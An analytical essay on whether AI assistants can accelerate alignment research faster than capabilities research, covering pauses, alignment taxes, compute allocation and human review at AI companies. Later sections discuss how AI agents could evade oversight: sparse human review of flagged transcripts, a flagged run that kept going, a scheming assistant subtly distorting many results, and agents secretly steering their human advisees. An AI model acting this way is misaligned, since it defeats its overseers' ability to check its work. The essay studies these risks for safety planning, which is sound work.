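
Comparing *A* with *C* makes sense for someone who can decide whether anyone speeds up, which a single developer usually can't. If its rivals would use assistants for capabilities research anyway, abstaining prevents only the acceleration that the developer itself would have caused.

Take again a gap of 24 months at today's pace, which shrinks to 12 if every developer uses assistants.

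| What happens if this developer abstains | Length of the gap | Alignment work without assistants | Speed-up at which assistants add work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everybody else abstains too | 24 months | 24 months | *A* above 2 |
| Rivals still speed capabilities up 1.6 times | 15 months | 15 months | *A* above 1.25 |
| Capabilities speed up twofold regardless | 12 months | 12 months | *A* above 1 |

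For an alignment team inside a large AI company, capabilities usually speed up almost regardless of whether the team uses AI assistants. Its colleagues already use the same general-purpose models to improve the next generation, so refusing to use them for alignment would slow down only alignment. Almost any real speed-up in alignment research is therefore worth having for such a team.

The same reasoning can mislead a group of developers. Suppose *A* is 1.5 and each developer believes that its rivals would speed capabilities up 1.6 times even if it abstained. If it joins in, it gets 12 × 1.5 = 18 months of alignment work, compared with 15 if it abstains, so it joins. Every developer makes the same calculation, so they all get 18 months, whereas an agreement to abstain would have given them 24.

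A pause of fixed length works differently because its length doesn't depend on how fast capabilities research would otherwise have gone. If developers stop that research for six months, they gain 6 × *A* months of alignment work, or about 21 in the example. The total for the whole period is then *A* × (*G*/*C* + 6), or about 64 months.

A lead over rivals is less dependable than a pause that everybody observes. If a developer is six months ahead at its rival's present speed and the rival then doubles that speed, the developer can stop for only three months before the rival catches up. Anyone planning to use a lead for alignment work has to measure it by how fast rivals will be moving when the work begins.

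### Which research speeds up more

Leike conceded in 2022 that assistants might speed up capabilities research more than alignment. Christiano gave roughly even odds that AI would surpass people at advancing AI before it made progress on alignment, which implies a large chance of a period in which *C* is high and *A* is still close to one. The two Anthropic studies count as progress on alignment, so for measurable problems, AI seems to have made progress before surpassing people at advancing AI. It is not yet clear which will happen first for conceptual work.

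A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, which is a reason to expect it to be automated first. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities research by things that are easy to measure, such as revenue from AI or, later, the production of chips and electricity, but to judge alignment they must rely on human assessments, which may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also try again after nearly any failure, while a failure of alignment may be permanent. The commenter thought that if this difference comes from the subjects themselves, no amount of work on automated alignment could remove it. The people who worry least about it would then push ahead fastest, and only norms or laws could hold them back.

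Carlsmith replied that he thought this very possible, and that norms and laws would probably have to play an important part.

Another commenter questioned how sharply the two kinds of research differ. The commenter had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The commenter attributed the discrepancy to a mistaken assumption about what one experiment measured, and finding that mistake takes a conceptual insight. If ordinary science depends on such insights, companies have commercial reasons to make AI good at them, and alignment research will benefit.

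Carlsmith accepted part of this. He expects AI to handle the alignment research that resembles biology or computer science by about the time it handles those fields. That leaves the research that people can judge only by argument, where companies have less reason to solve the problem.

Whether assistants help depends on how large that part is. Suppose capabilities research goes twice as fast, and assistants do their share of alignment research ten times as fast as people would. *A* then exceeds *C* only if people keep less than about 44% of the alignment work. If they keep 40%, *A* is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/10), or about 2.2, which is slightly more than *C*, but at 50% it is less than *C*.

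Slow feedback could also hold alignment back, as Chen and colleagues fear. Slow feedback affects even research that people can measure well, and it might become more common as developers study how AI behaves over long projects.

### The doubling at Anthropic

*C* has recently become easier to estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and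 tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

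If the pace has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, *C* is about 1.8 when counting only AI's contribution. A gap of 24 months at the old pace would then last about 13. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old one, as the lower estimate has it, *C* is about 1.3 and the gap lasts about 18 months. In both cases, assistants could beat the pace they need to match.

Doubling the rate of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' work. Cotra (2026) sets out the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress in capabilities comes partly from more training compute and partly from software improvements that get more out of each unit of compute. If total progress becomes twice as fast while training compute grows as before, software must supply the whole increase. If software supplied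 between half and two-thirds of the earlier progress, it would now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Finding those improvements takes labour and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same compute requires four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more labour, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. The company's staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

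This gives a reason to hope that *A* exceeds *C*. Suppose alignment researchers get the same tenfold help, and their work depends on experiments to the same degree. Alignment research then goes √10, or about 3.2, times as fast, while capabilities progress goes only twice as fast, because part of it comes from training compute, which assistants don't increase. Alignment researchers would need only a fourfold speed-up of their labour to keep pace with capabilities.

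Alignment researchers may not get the speedup they need. In the first example, where people keep a fifth of the work, their labour speeds up 3.6 times. If experiments hold them back as much as they hold back capabilities researchers, alignment research as a whole speeds up only √3.6, or about 1.9 times, just short of what they need. OpenAI's task figures for October imply a smaller speedup, with a limit of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times for labour alone. But some alignment research needs very little computing power. Each training run in the August study took about half an hour on one processor, and conceptual work may need no experiments at all.

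METR measured only the capabilities side. A developer could estimate the alignment side by recording how long comparable alignment projects take with and without assistants, including the time people spend checking the assistants' work.

### When AI research might run without people

Pistillo and colleagues report that the leading companies now expect to hand AI research over to AI completely in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher fits that range. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though people still set the general direction and make the most important decisions.

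Extrapolating Anthropic's figures gives an earlier date. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

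Both extrapolations assume that a recent trend will continue. In July, before METR's assessment appeared, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) put the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if governments took no decisive action. The latest surprise, however, was that progress was faster than expected. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies misalignment risk, had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's range starts at about 1.3 and centres on two.

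The speed of research after full automation is even less certain. Pistillo and colleagues cite several hypotheses under which AI research would make several years of progress in one. If five years of progress took one year, a gap of 24 months at today's pace would last less than five months.

Human involvement in alignment research then becomes the limit. However fast the assistants are, *A* cannot exceed 1/*h*, so for *A* to exceed *C*, people must do less than 1/*C* of the work. That means less than half when capabilities research goes twice as fast, less than a fifth when it goes five times as fast, and less than a tenth when it goes ten times as fast. These limits are generous, since they assume that the assistants' share takes no time. If assistants work ten times as fast as people and capabilities research goes five times as fast, people can do only 11% of the work. A developer in that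 position has to hand nearly all of its alignment research to assistants, including most of the checking, or slow down its capabilities research.

Carlsmith also expects AI systems to become too capable to control quite soon if people fail to automate alignment research, human labour no longer limits capabilities research, and nobody holds capabilities back for long.

Scarce computing power might keep *C* from rising that much. On Cotra's assumptions, 100 times as much labour speeds up software progress only tenfold if experiment compute stays the same, and the speedup would shrink further as ideas get harder to find. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers who thought that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than today. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating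 further over the next year. Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

### Plans for buying time

The other way to get more from an assistant is to lengthen the gap. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the options by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. The last column below applies the 3.6 speed-up to his lead times, assuming developers spend all the time on alignment.

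| Plan | Who secures the time | Lead time | Alignment work at today's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | About 36 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | About 4 to 11 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | About 7 to 32 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team works inside a company | None secured | Depends on the team's size |

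In Plan D the team has little computing power and has to use whatever gap occurs. If it had a tenth of today's alignment researchers, even a speed-up of 3.6 would let it do only about a third as much work each month as all of today's researchers do. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for the case where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. He puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

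The speed-up is unlikely to stay constant for ten years, so the figure for Plan A is only a rough guide. The ratios are more reliable. Ten years under Plan A is 60 times as long as two months under Plan C, a much larger factor than any plausible improvement in the assistants. Raising their speed from ten to 100 times that of people increases *A* by about a third.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario as a detailed version of Plan A, and they intend it as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

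### When to stop

A company that can pause for only a few months has to choose when to do it. Before useful AI assistants exist, a month's pause adds only a month of alignment work, while the same pause afterwards adds several times as much. Carlsmith calls the best period the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to transform safety work but not yet able to disempower humanity, given the precautions people take.

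The alignment roadmap that accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* turns this into a schedule for a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months. The first phase is preparation, which lasts until AI makes research labour at AI companies about three times as productive. In the second phase, the company gets as much safety work as it can from its assistants while capabilities continue to grow. It then pauses until it hands the research over to AI. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, Anthropic has already left the first phase.

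Under the roadmap, the company should normally start the pause once its AI is capable enough that, if aligned, it could take over both capabilities research and technical safety work. Stopping earlier would waste part of the lead, because less safety work would get done each month and researchers would have weaker systems to study. During the pause, the company uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy and good at safety work. It keeps some in reserve because the AI will need time to align its successors before rivals catch up.

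The case against going further before stopping is that danger rises while the gain in research shrinks. The roadmap assumes that catastrophe is less likely before the threshold than after it. Beyond the threshold, the main limit on safety research would be how quickly people can understand it, so smarter assistants would have to wait for them. In the formula, *s* would rise, but *h* might rise too. If assistants became 100 times as fast as people, but their work was so hard to follow that the people's share grew from 20% to 30%, *A* would fall from 3.6 to 3.3.

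A company with a large lead can pause before the threshold and still have time left when it gets there. Slowing early may also take away almost none of the company's lead if rivals depend mainly on models and methods that leak from it, because they then slow down as well.

A company needs unusual judgement to follow this schedule while under pressure to continue. The roadmap, a rough draft, predicts that in practice companies will push capabilities past the threshold too quickly and then keep people involved for too long. It describes AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows the plan, because a few months is so little time.

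Carlsmith also has doubts about the sweet spot. It might not exist, if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or capabilities might advance through it too fast for anybody to benefit. People may also doubt that a company racing toward dangerous capabilities will keep its promise to stop at the last moment. And the argument for waiting assumes that the total amount of restraint is fixed, but an early pause might make a later one easier by giving governments and companies practice in coordinating.

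An early pause can be better if it leads to a longer one. Suppose *A*, the speed-up from AI assistants, is 1.5 now and will be 3.6 later. A six-month pause would produce nine months of alignment work now and about 21 later, so a company with only six months should wait. But if stopping now led to a three-year international agreement, the company would get 54 months of work even if the speed-up stayed at 1.5. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible for a similar reason. Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2040*, thinks an early pause would show China that the US was serious and help to negotiate a longer slowdown.

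Assistants could themselves help lengthen the gap. The roadmap suggests using them to develop technology for verifying international agreements and to demonstrate risks to skeptical governments. If a developer moved a fifth of its alignment effort to such work, it would still get more alignment work done overall if the gap grew by more than a quarter. For example, lengthening a 12-month gap to 18 months would raise the total from 43 months of alignment work to about 51.

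### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a milder form of restraint. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legislation to limit the speed of self-improvement. The proposal, as Lifland quotes it, would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially.

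The restriction covers only capabilities research, so alignment researchers could use the new model from the first day. For two or three months they would have a better assistant than capabilities researchers. The wait therefore lengthens the gap and also raises *A* relative to *C*, so it helps the assistant route more than a general slowdown of the same length would.

The added time is modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every incremental improvement in models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days. The two results agree,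 but they aren't independent because both rely on the same project's modelling. With *A* at 3.6, a 126-day delay allows about 15 months of alignment work.

The delay is short because researchers continue capabilities work during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. A six-week delay to a large training run has even less effect if other research continues. Lifland estimates from his modelling that it would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

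Anthropic has promised that for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If self-improvement ran through six more generations of Claude, as he supposes, the waits would total 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate the actual delay at 37 days, which at a speed-up of 3.6 is enough for about four months of alignment work.

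Lifland nevertheless calls the 14-day wait non-negligible and sees value in practising the technique, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In September Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days, slightly less than each day of a 14-day wait. If each day of a longer wait added no more than that, gaining one extra year would require waiting nearly six months after every new frontier model.

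## Whether developers can afford the assistant route under competition

A developer that aligns its assistant, checks the research and waits for results spends money and time that a less careful rival can put into capabilities. Leike divides such costs into three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the early days of ChatGPT. The performance tax is the ability a model loses when developers align it. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a model's basic training and having a version aligned well enough to use.

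Leike converts lost performance into money by asking how much extra computing power the aligned model needs to catch up. If it must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four attempts instead of the three extra ones.) For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, he guessed that the development tax was 5% to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, which it was built on. The delay was about nine months at first but fell to about three because the team could reuse its code and data.

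In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) considers similar drawbacks in a contest between AI systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it is ready about as soon. How much each matters depends on the contest. If the first AI past some threshold rapidly improves itself and gives its owner control of the future, a project that finishes 100 days after its rival will lose, even if its system costs half as much and can do twice as much. If AI agents take over the economy over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and performance decide the outcome.

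The two schemes fit together fairly well for an assistant that a company uses only for its own alignment research.

| Alignment tax | Competitiveness it reduces | Effect on an in-house assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | Performance, or cost if extra computing makes up the loss | Each result takes more computing power |
| Development | Cost | The company spends more before the assistant can start |
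| Time to deployment | Date | Less of the timing gap is left when the assistant starts |

### Why delay matters more than performance

Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a market, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted those two, though he grants that other differences may explain this. An in-house alignment assistant doesn't have to compete for customers, so it can use ten times as much computing power per result as an unaligned model and still be worth running.

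Suppose the alignment research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget if the assistant carried no tax. A tax of 1,000% would add ten times that amount, bringing the total to 11%. Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold cost could be acceptable, depending on how much work the assistant has to do. In this example, a hundredfold cost would equal the model's development budget.

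The cost stays manageable only if the tax doesn't keep growing. If the multiplier doubled with each generation, alignment research would take 11% of the development budget for one model, then 22%, 44% and 88% for the next three. Leike also considers a case where a fixed amount of research produces a solution that works for every later system. In that case, what matters is whether people can raise the total sum before it is too late, not what percentage of the budget it takes.

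Delay uses up part of the timing gap, which a company can't recover by spending more money. In the earlier example, three months of testing reduced the alignment work done in a 12-month gap from 43 months' worth to 35. A performance tax doesn't reduce the work done in the gap as long as the company can run the extra attempts in parallel. If the assistant has to make them one after another, or stop for approval at every step, the performance tax also causes delay.

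Leike's argument also leaves out a competitor inside the building. The alignment assistant uses chips that the capabilities teams want, and AI assistance makes those chips more valuable to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes research labour ten times as productive, an additional unit of compute yields about 3.5 times (10^0.55) as much software progress as before. A company that uses that unit for alignment therefore gives up 3.5 times as much capabilities progress. Tadepalli expects companies to respond by expanding their research compute in proportion to the help they get from AI. On this account, AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. Assistants may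 raise the value of compute in alignment research just as much, but a company can't sell most of what that research produces.

### When the tax is highest

The amount of safety work a technology needs depends on how powerful it is, so the safety tax varies with capability. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) defines the required tax at each level of capability as the ratio of the safety work needed by then to the capabilities work done by then. Some problems need solving only once. For example, engineers who have error-correcting codes can keep using them against noisy signals with very little extra work. Others, such as computer security, need ongoing work because each new kind of system brings new weaknesses. Most technologies have both kinds of problem, so the tax typically rises from almost nothing, peaks while people are still learning how to make the technology safe, and then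 settles at a lower level.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax's peak height matters most for whether developers can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and the tax's long-run level. The long-run tax has to be low because competition has plenty of time to wear it down.

A sudden peak in the required tax can take up a much larger share of developers' effort than the tax rate suggests. Suppose developers have done 100 units of capabilities work and ten of safety work, and a 10% tax has been enough. The next model takes 20 more units of capabilities work and raises the required tax to 30%. Safety work now has to total 36 units (30% of 120), so developers must do 26 more units of it alongside the 20 units of capabilities work. Safety then takes 57% of their effort in that period. If they had done ten extra units of safety work in advance, it would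 take 44%.

When the safety tax peaks for AI matters a good deal to the assistant route. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) tentatively places the peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as smart as people have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe, since they would struggle to build a power base or secretly run a leading AI laboratory. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of aligning it. In between, AI may have automated capabilities research far more thoroughly than safety research, because capabilities are easier to measure and good safety work may require philosophical skill.

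The expected fall after the peak depends on AI acquiring that skill. Will Aldred, commenting on the post, put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at 30% to 40%, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt replied that aligning stronger systems needs only a weaker skill, reasoning well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Developers could train AI for this on small problems whose answers they know. As with Carlsmith's similar plan for automating conceptual research, success on those problems may not carry over to the questions nobody can test.

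An assistant can arrive well before the peak and still fail to lower it. Automating safety research faster than capabilities research lowers the required tax, as Cotton-Barratt points out, while the reverse raises it. Let *T* be the amount of alignment work that each unit of capabilities work requires. If assistants multiply the alignment work a given budget produces by *A* and the capabilities work by *C*, the required ratio of alignment spending to capabilities spending is

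*T* × *C*/*A*.

The table sets *T* to 0.5 at the peak, purely for illustration, and assumes assistants do their share of alignment research ten times as fast as people.

| Use of assistants | *A* | *C* | Alignment's share of research spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Capabilities research only | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Capabilities and half of alignment research | 1.8 | 2 | 35% |
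| Capabilities and four-fifths of alignment research | 3.6 | 2 | 22% |

An assistant that can do only half of the alignment research leaves the peak tax slightly higher than if nobody had assistants. The relevant *A* is also the one for research needed at the peak. If that research is mostly conceptual, large speed-ups on measurable problems will lower the tax before the peak, when developers can already bear it easily. Those speed-ups still help if developers use the savings to do some of the later work in advance.

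### Spending most on the riskiest tasks

Expensive safety measures can add little to a developer's average cost if the developer uses them only where a mistake could be catastrophic. The usual objection to them assumes that the developer uses them for everything. Suppose 0.1% of tasks go to an agent that costs 100 times as much as usual, because several monitors watch it or because developers have tested it far more thoroughly. The total cost is then 0.999 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099 times the ordinary amount, an increase of about 10%.

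The saving depends on identifying the dangerous tasks accurately. If the system that sorts tasks also sends 1% of harmless ones to the expensive agent, costs rise by about 109%. Any dangerous task it misses never reaches the expensive agent. Sorting is easiest for decisions that a company can list ahead of time, such as approving a large training run, releasing a model or switching off a monitor. Banks similarly give only a few employees direct access to accounts.

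Alignment research is harder to sort into risky and safe tasks. A safety assessment may rest on thousands of results, and a scheming assistant could slightly distort many ordinary ones instead of falsifying one that looks important. The developer would therefore have to treat a larger share of the work as risky. If a tenth of an alignment team's tasks needed the expensive agent, its research would cost 10.9 times as much. That is almost the same as the tax in Leike's example, which came to 11% of a model's development budget, so even this might be affordable. The proposal works well when the extra resource needed is computing power. It helps much less when the work needs human attention, which is scarce even when a company has money to spend.

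### Whether companies would choose to pay

Even if companies can afford to use AI assistants for alignment research, they may not do so. AI companies already employ many researchers with human-level ability, and they assign most of them to capabilities. If it will make sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it should make sense to put most human researchers on it now. Since companies don't do this, they will probably divide AI labour as they divide their staff. A company that says it must stay ahead of a rival today will have the same reason when its assistant is ready, because the rival may be only a few months behind. OpenAI's failure to keep its promise to the Superalignment team is a precedent.

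Companies can answer that their priorities will change because future systems will be much more dangerous than present ones. They might, but companies could make that promise more credible by starting to change them now, before the pressure on them grows.

A better answer is that the share of research effort devoted to alignment may not have to change. A company that keeps that share at 5% will get far more alignment research from it once AI supplies most of the labour. Scarce compute might also hold back capabilities research more than alignment research. In Cotton-Barratt's framework, a constant 5% is enough if the required tax stays low, but it fails at a peak where the tax is several times higher, unless assistants have lowered the peak or the company has built up enough safety work beforehand.

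Anthropic began to publish figures on its own use of computing power in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development in a single week, 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The 6% may therefore understate the company's safety effort. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down.

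Anthropic can clearly afford alignment research with measurable results, even on a small share of its budget. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to research, which is only a guess, 6% of the research half would be about $300 million. A team of agents working on one alignment failure for 48 hours costs roughly $5,300, so that money would pay for about 57,000 such teams in a quarter, though large experiments and skilled people are harder to get.

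The share of staff working on safety is harder to establish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at publications instead, using a language model to classify their titles. The results are hard to compare across companies because Google DeepMind's index of papers is very different from the posts on OpenAI's or Anthropic's website. A company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capabilities work secret would also look more committed to safety than it is.

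Competition also limits what outsiders can verify. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, telling METR that the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had also planned to verify how much compute the company gives to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check dropped out of the assessment partway through. Anthropic says it will place independent evaluators inside the company to monitor such figures.

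Compute use is easier to audit than a developer's intentions. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job they run, with its chip-hours, its purpose and the model involved. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That precision should be enough to confirm the change in their example, where capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, but it may be too coarse to confirm a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

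If regulators required more safety compute, companies would have to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a regulated developer to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the model, taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time before each advance but makes customers wait longer for better models. If customers would gain enough from the finished technology, the wait hurts them more than giving up some compute now.

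In Gan's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. The best tested rule that also slows capabilities research lowers the probability by no more than one further percentage point. These numbers depend heavily on the model's assumption about how much safety research can achieve, and the remaining risk is still very high. But a company afraid of falling behind may be more willing to give up some revenue than to slow down. It would still lose customers to rivals unless the rule applied to them too.

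### How competition wears down human checking

Companies are most tempted to save on the people who check the work. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents write more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, and about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time in August 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, completing most of each task from a high-level request while people supervised, corrected and approved the work. The 26% figure is based on AI judgement, since IT之家 reports that Claude studied how people and AI did the work and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

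People review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of them. From this, Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review at most about 0.0001% of the activity on the company's most-used internal platform. The equivalent figure for coding agents at OpenAI is 0.001% to 0.01%. These figures cover review for dangerous behaviour, so they don't show how often researchers check whether an agent's results are correct. Automated systems do the rest of the monitoring, and one of them blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions at Anthropic in August, according to IT之家.

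Faster assistants give companies more reason to drop any remaining human step, because that step takes up a larger share of the schedule. Suppose a project takes people ten weeks, including one week of careful review. Assistants that work ten times as fast do the other nine weeks' work in 0.9 weeks. The review still takes a week, but it now accounts for 53% of the schedule instead of 10%, and skipping it would more than double the company's speed. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies expect an early advantage to compound, in Anthropic's words, "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this will see each week spent on review as a permanent loss.

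Paying for human review would be easier than finding the reviewers. If a reviewer needed an hour for each of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, Anthropic would need 2,500 full-time reviewers. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, they would cost about $195 million a quarter, or 2% of what the company spends on compute and infrastructure. But it would be very difficult to hire that many people who can recognise subtle sabotage, and the agents would have to either wait for them or carry on unsupervised. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

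Companies can also keep a person in the process who makes decisions only in name. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic that its teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". They also cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time.

Competition affects the cost test because it lowers the amount of checking a company pays for, while the amount the research needs, *v*, stays the same. If the research needs 200 researcher-years of checking and the company pays for 50, the assistant route appears to need 150 fewer researcher-years than it does, and the missing checks raise the chance of error. Like Bowkis and colleagues, Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws, in their case to count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airports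 test their security staff this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers. If the government required one from every developer, careful review would not put any of them at a disadvantage.

### Alignment that pays for itself

Some alignment makes a model better at its job, so the performance tax can be negative. Leike's example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is again InstructGPT. On average, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion but had not been trained to help. Researchers inside a company likewise have little use for an assistant that fakes results or ignores instructions.

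The example is old, and the benefit does not extend to every kind of alignment. The ten best methods in Chen and colleagues' August study all made models worse at following instructions. Companies will pay to fix faults that users notice. They have much less commercial reason to pay for evidence that an assistant isn't scheming, because a model that schemes successfully looks just like a good product, and tests that find nothing don't improve the product. These tests are also among the more expensive parts of *a* and *v*.

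Alignment that pays for itself has a further drawback for the assistant route, because a more honest and obedient assistant is also a better capabilities researcher. The same improvement therefore raises both *A* and *C*. Gan finds a related effect in the economic model. A developer can commit a fixed share of compute to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work, and this has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities.

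## How to divide effort between the assistant and direct work

Alignment researchers have to choose what to work on before anyone knows how long the timing gap will last or how good the assistants will be. In a 2022 comment on Leike's proposal, Christiano judged that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. He saw help from AI as a significant reason for optimism and a major reason his own work might not matter in the long term. But he thought delegation could fail in many ways, so he still wanted people to do research in advance. The best argument he gave for doing only direct work was that working hard on alignment may be a great way to automate it. Even granting this, he thought researchers should spend quite a large fraction of their time on automation.

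Clymer (2025) leans further towards assistants in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*. He wants human researchers to concentrate on building AI systems that can safely replace them, and expects those systems to do most of the work of aligning more capable ones. He argues that AI could do years of research in a few months and, unlike people preparing years ahead, could study the systems it had to align. He would still have some people work directly on methods for superintelligence, in case progress is so fast that the assistants have almost no time to work. Carlsmith doesn't recommend a particular split.

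### What each kind of work adds

Direct work gives assistants ideas to build on and examples to learn from. Researchers who do conceptual work now and keep some of it private can also use it to test future assistants. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests asking AI systems to reproduce conceptual research that groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute never published. The AI could not have learned the answers in training, and the people who did the research could judge its attempt.

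Work on assistants makes later research faster. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (Hobbhahn, 2025) recommends building procedures that a developer can run with each new model as soon as it arrives. To use a new model as a monitor, for example, a developer would prepare tests of whether it hides its abilities or would collude with the system it watches. The developer would also have automated attacks on its safeguards ready to run. If the model passed the tests, the developer could use it for safety work immediately.

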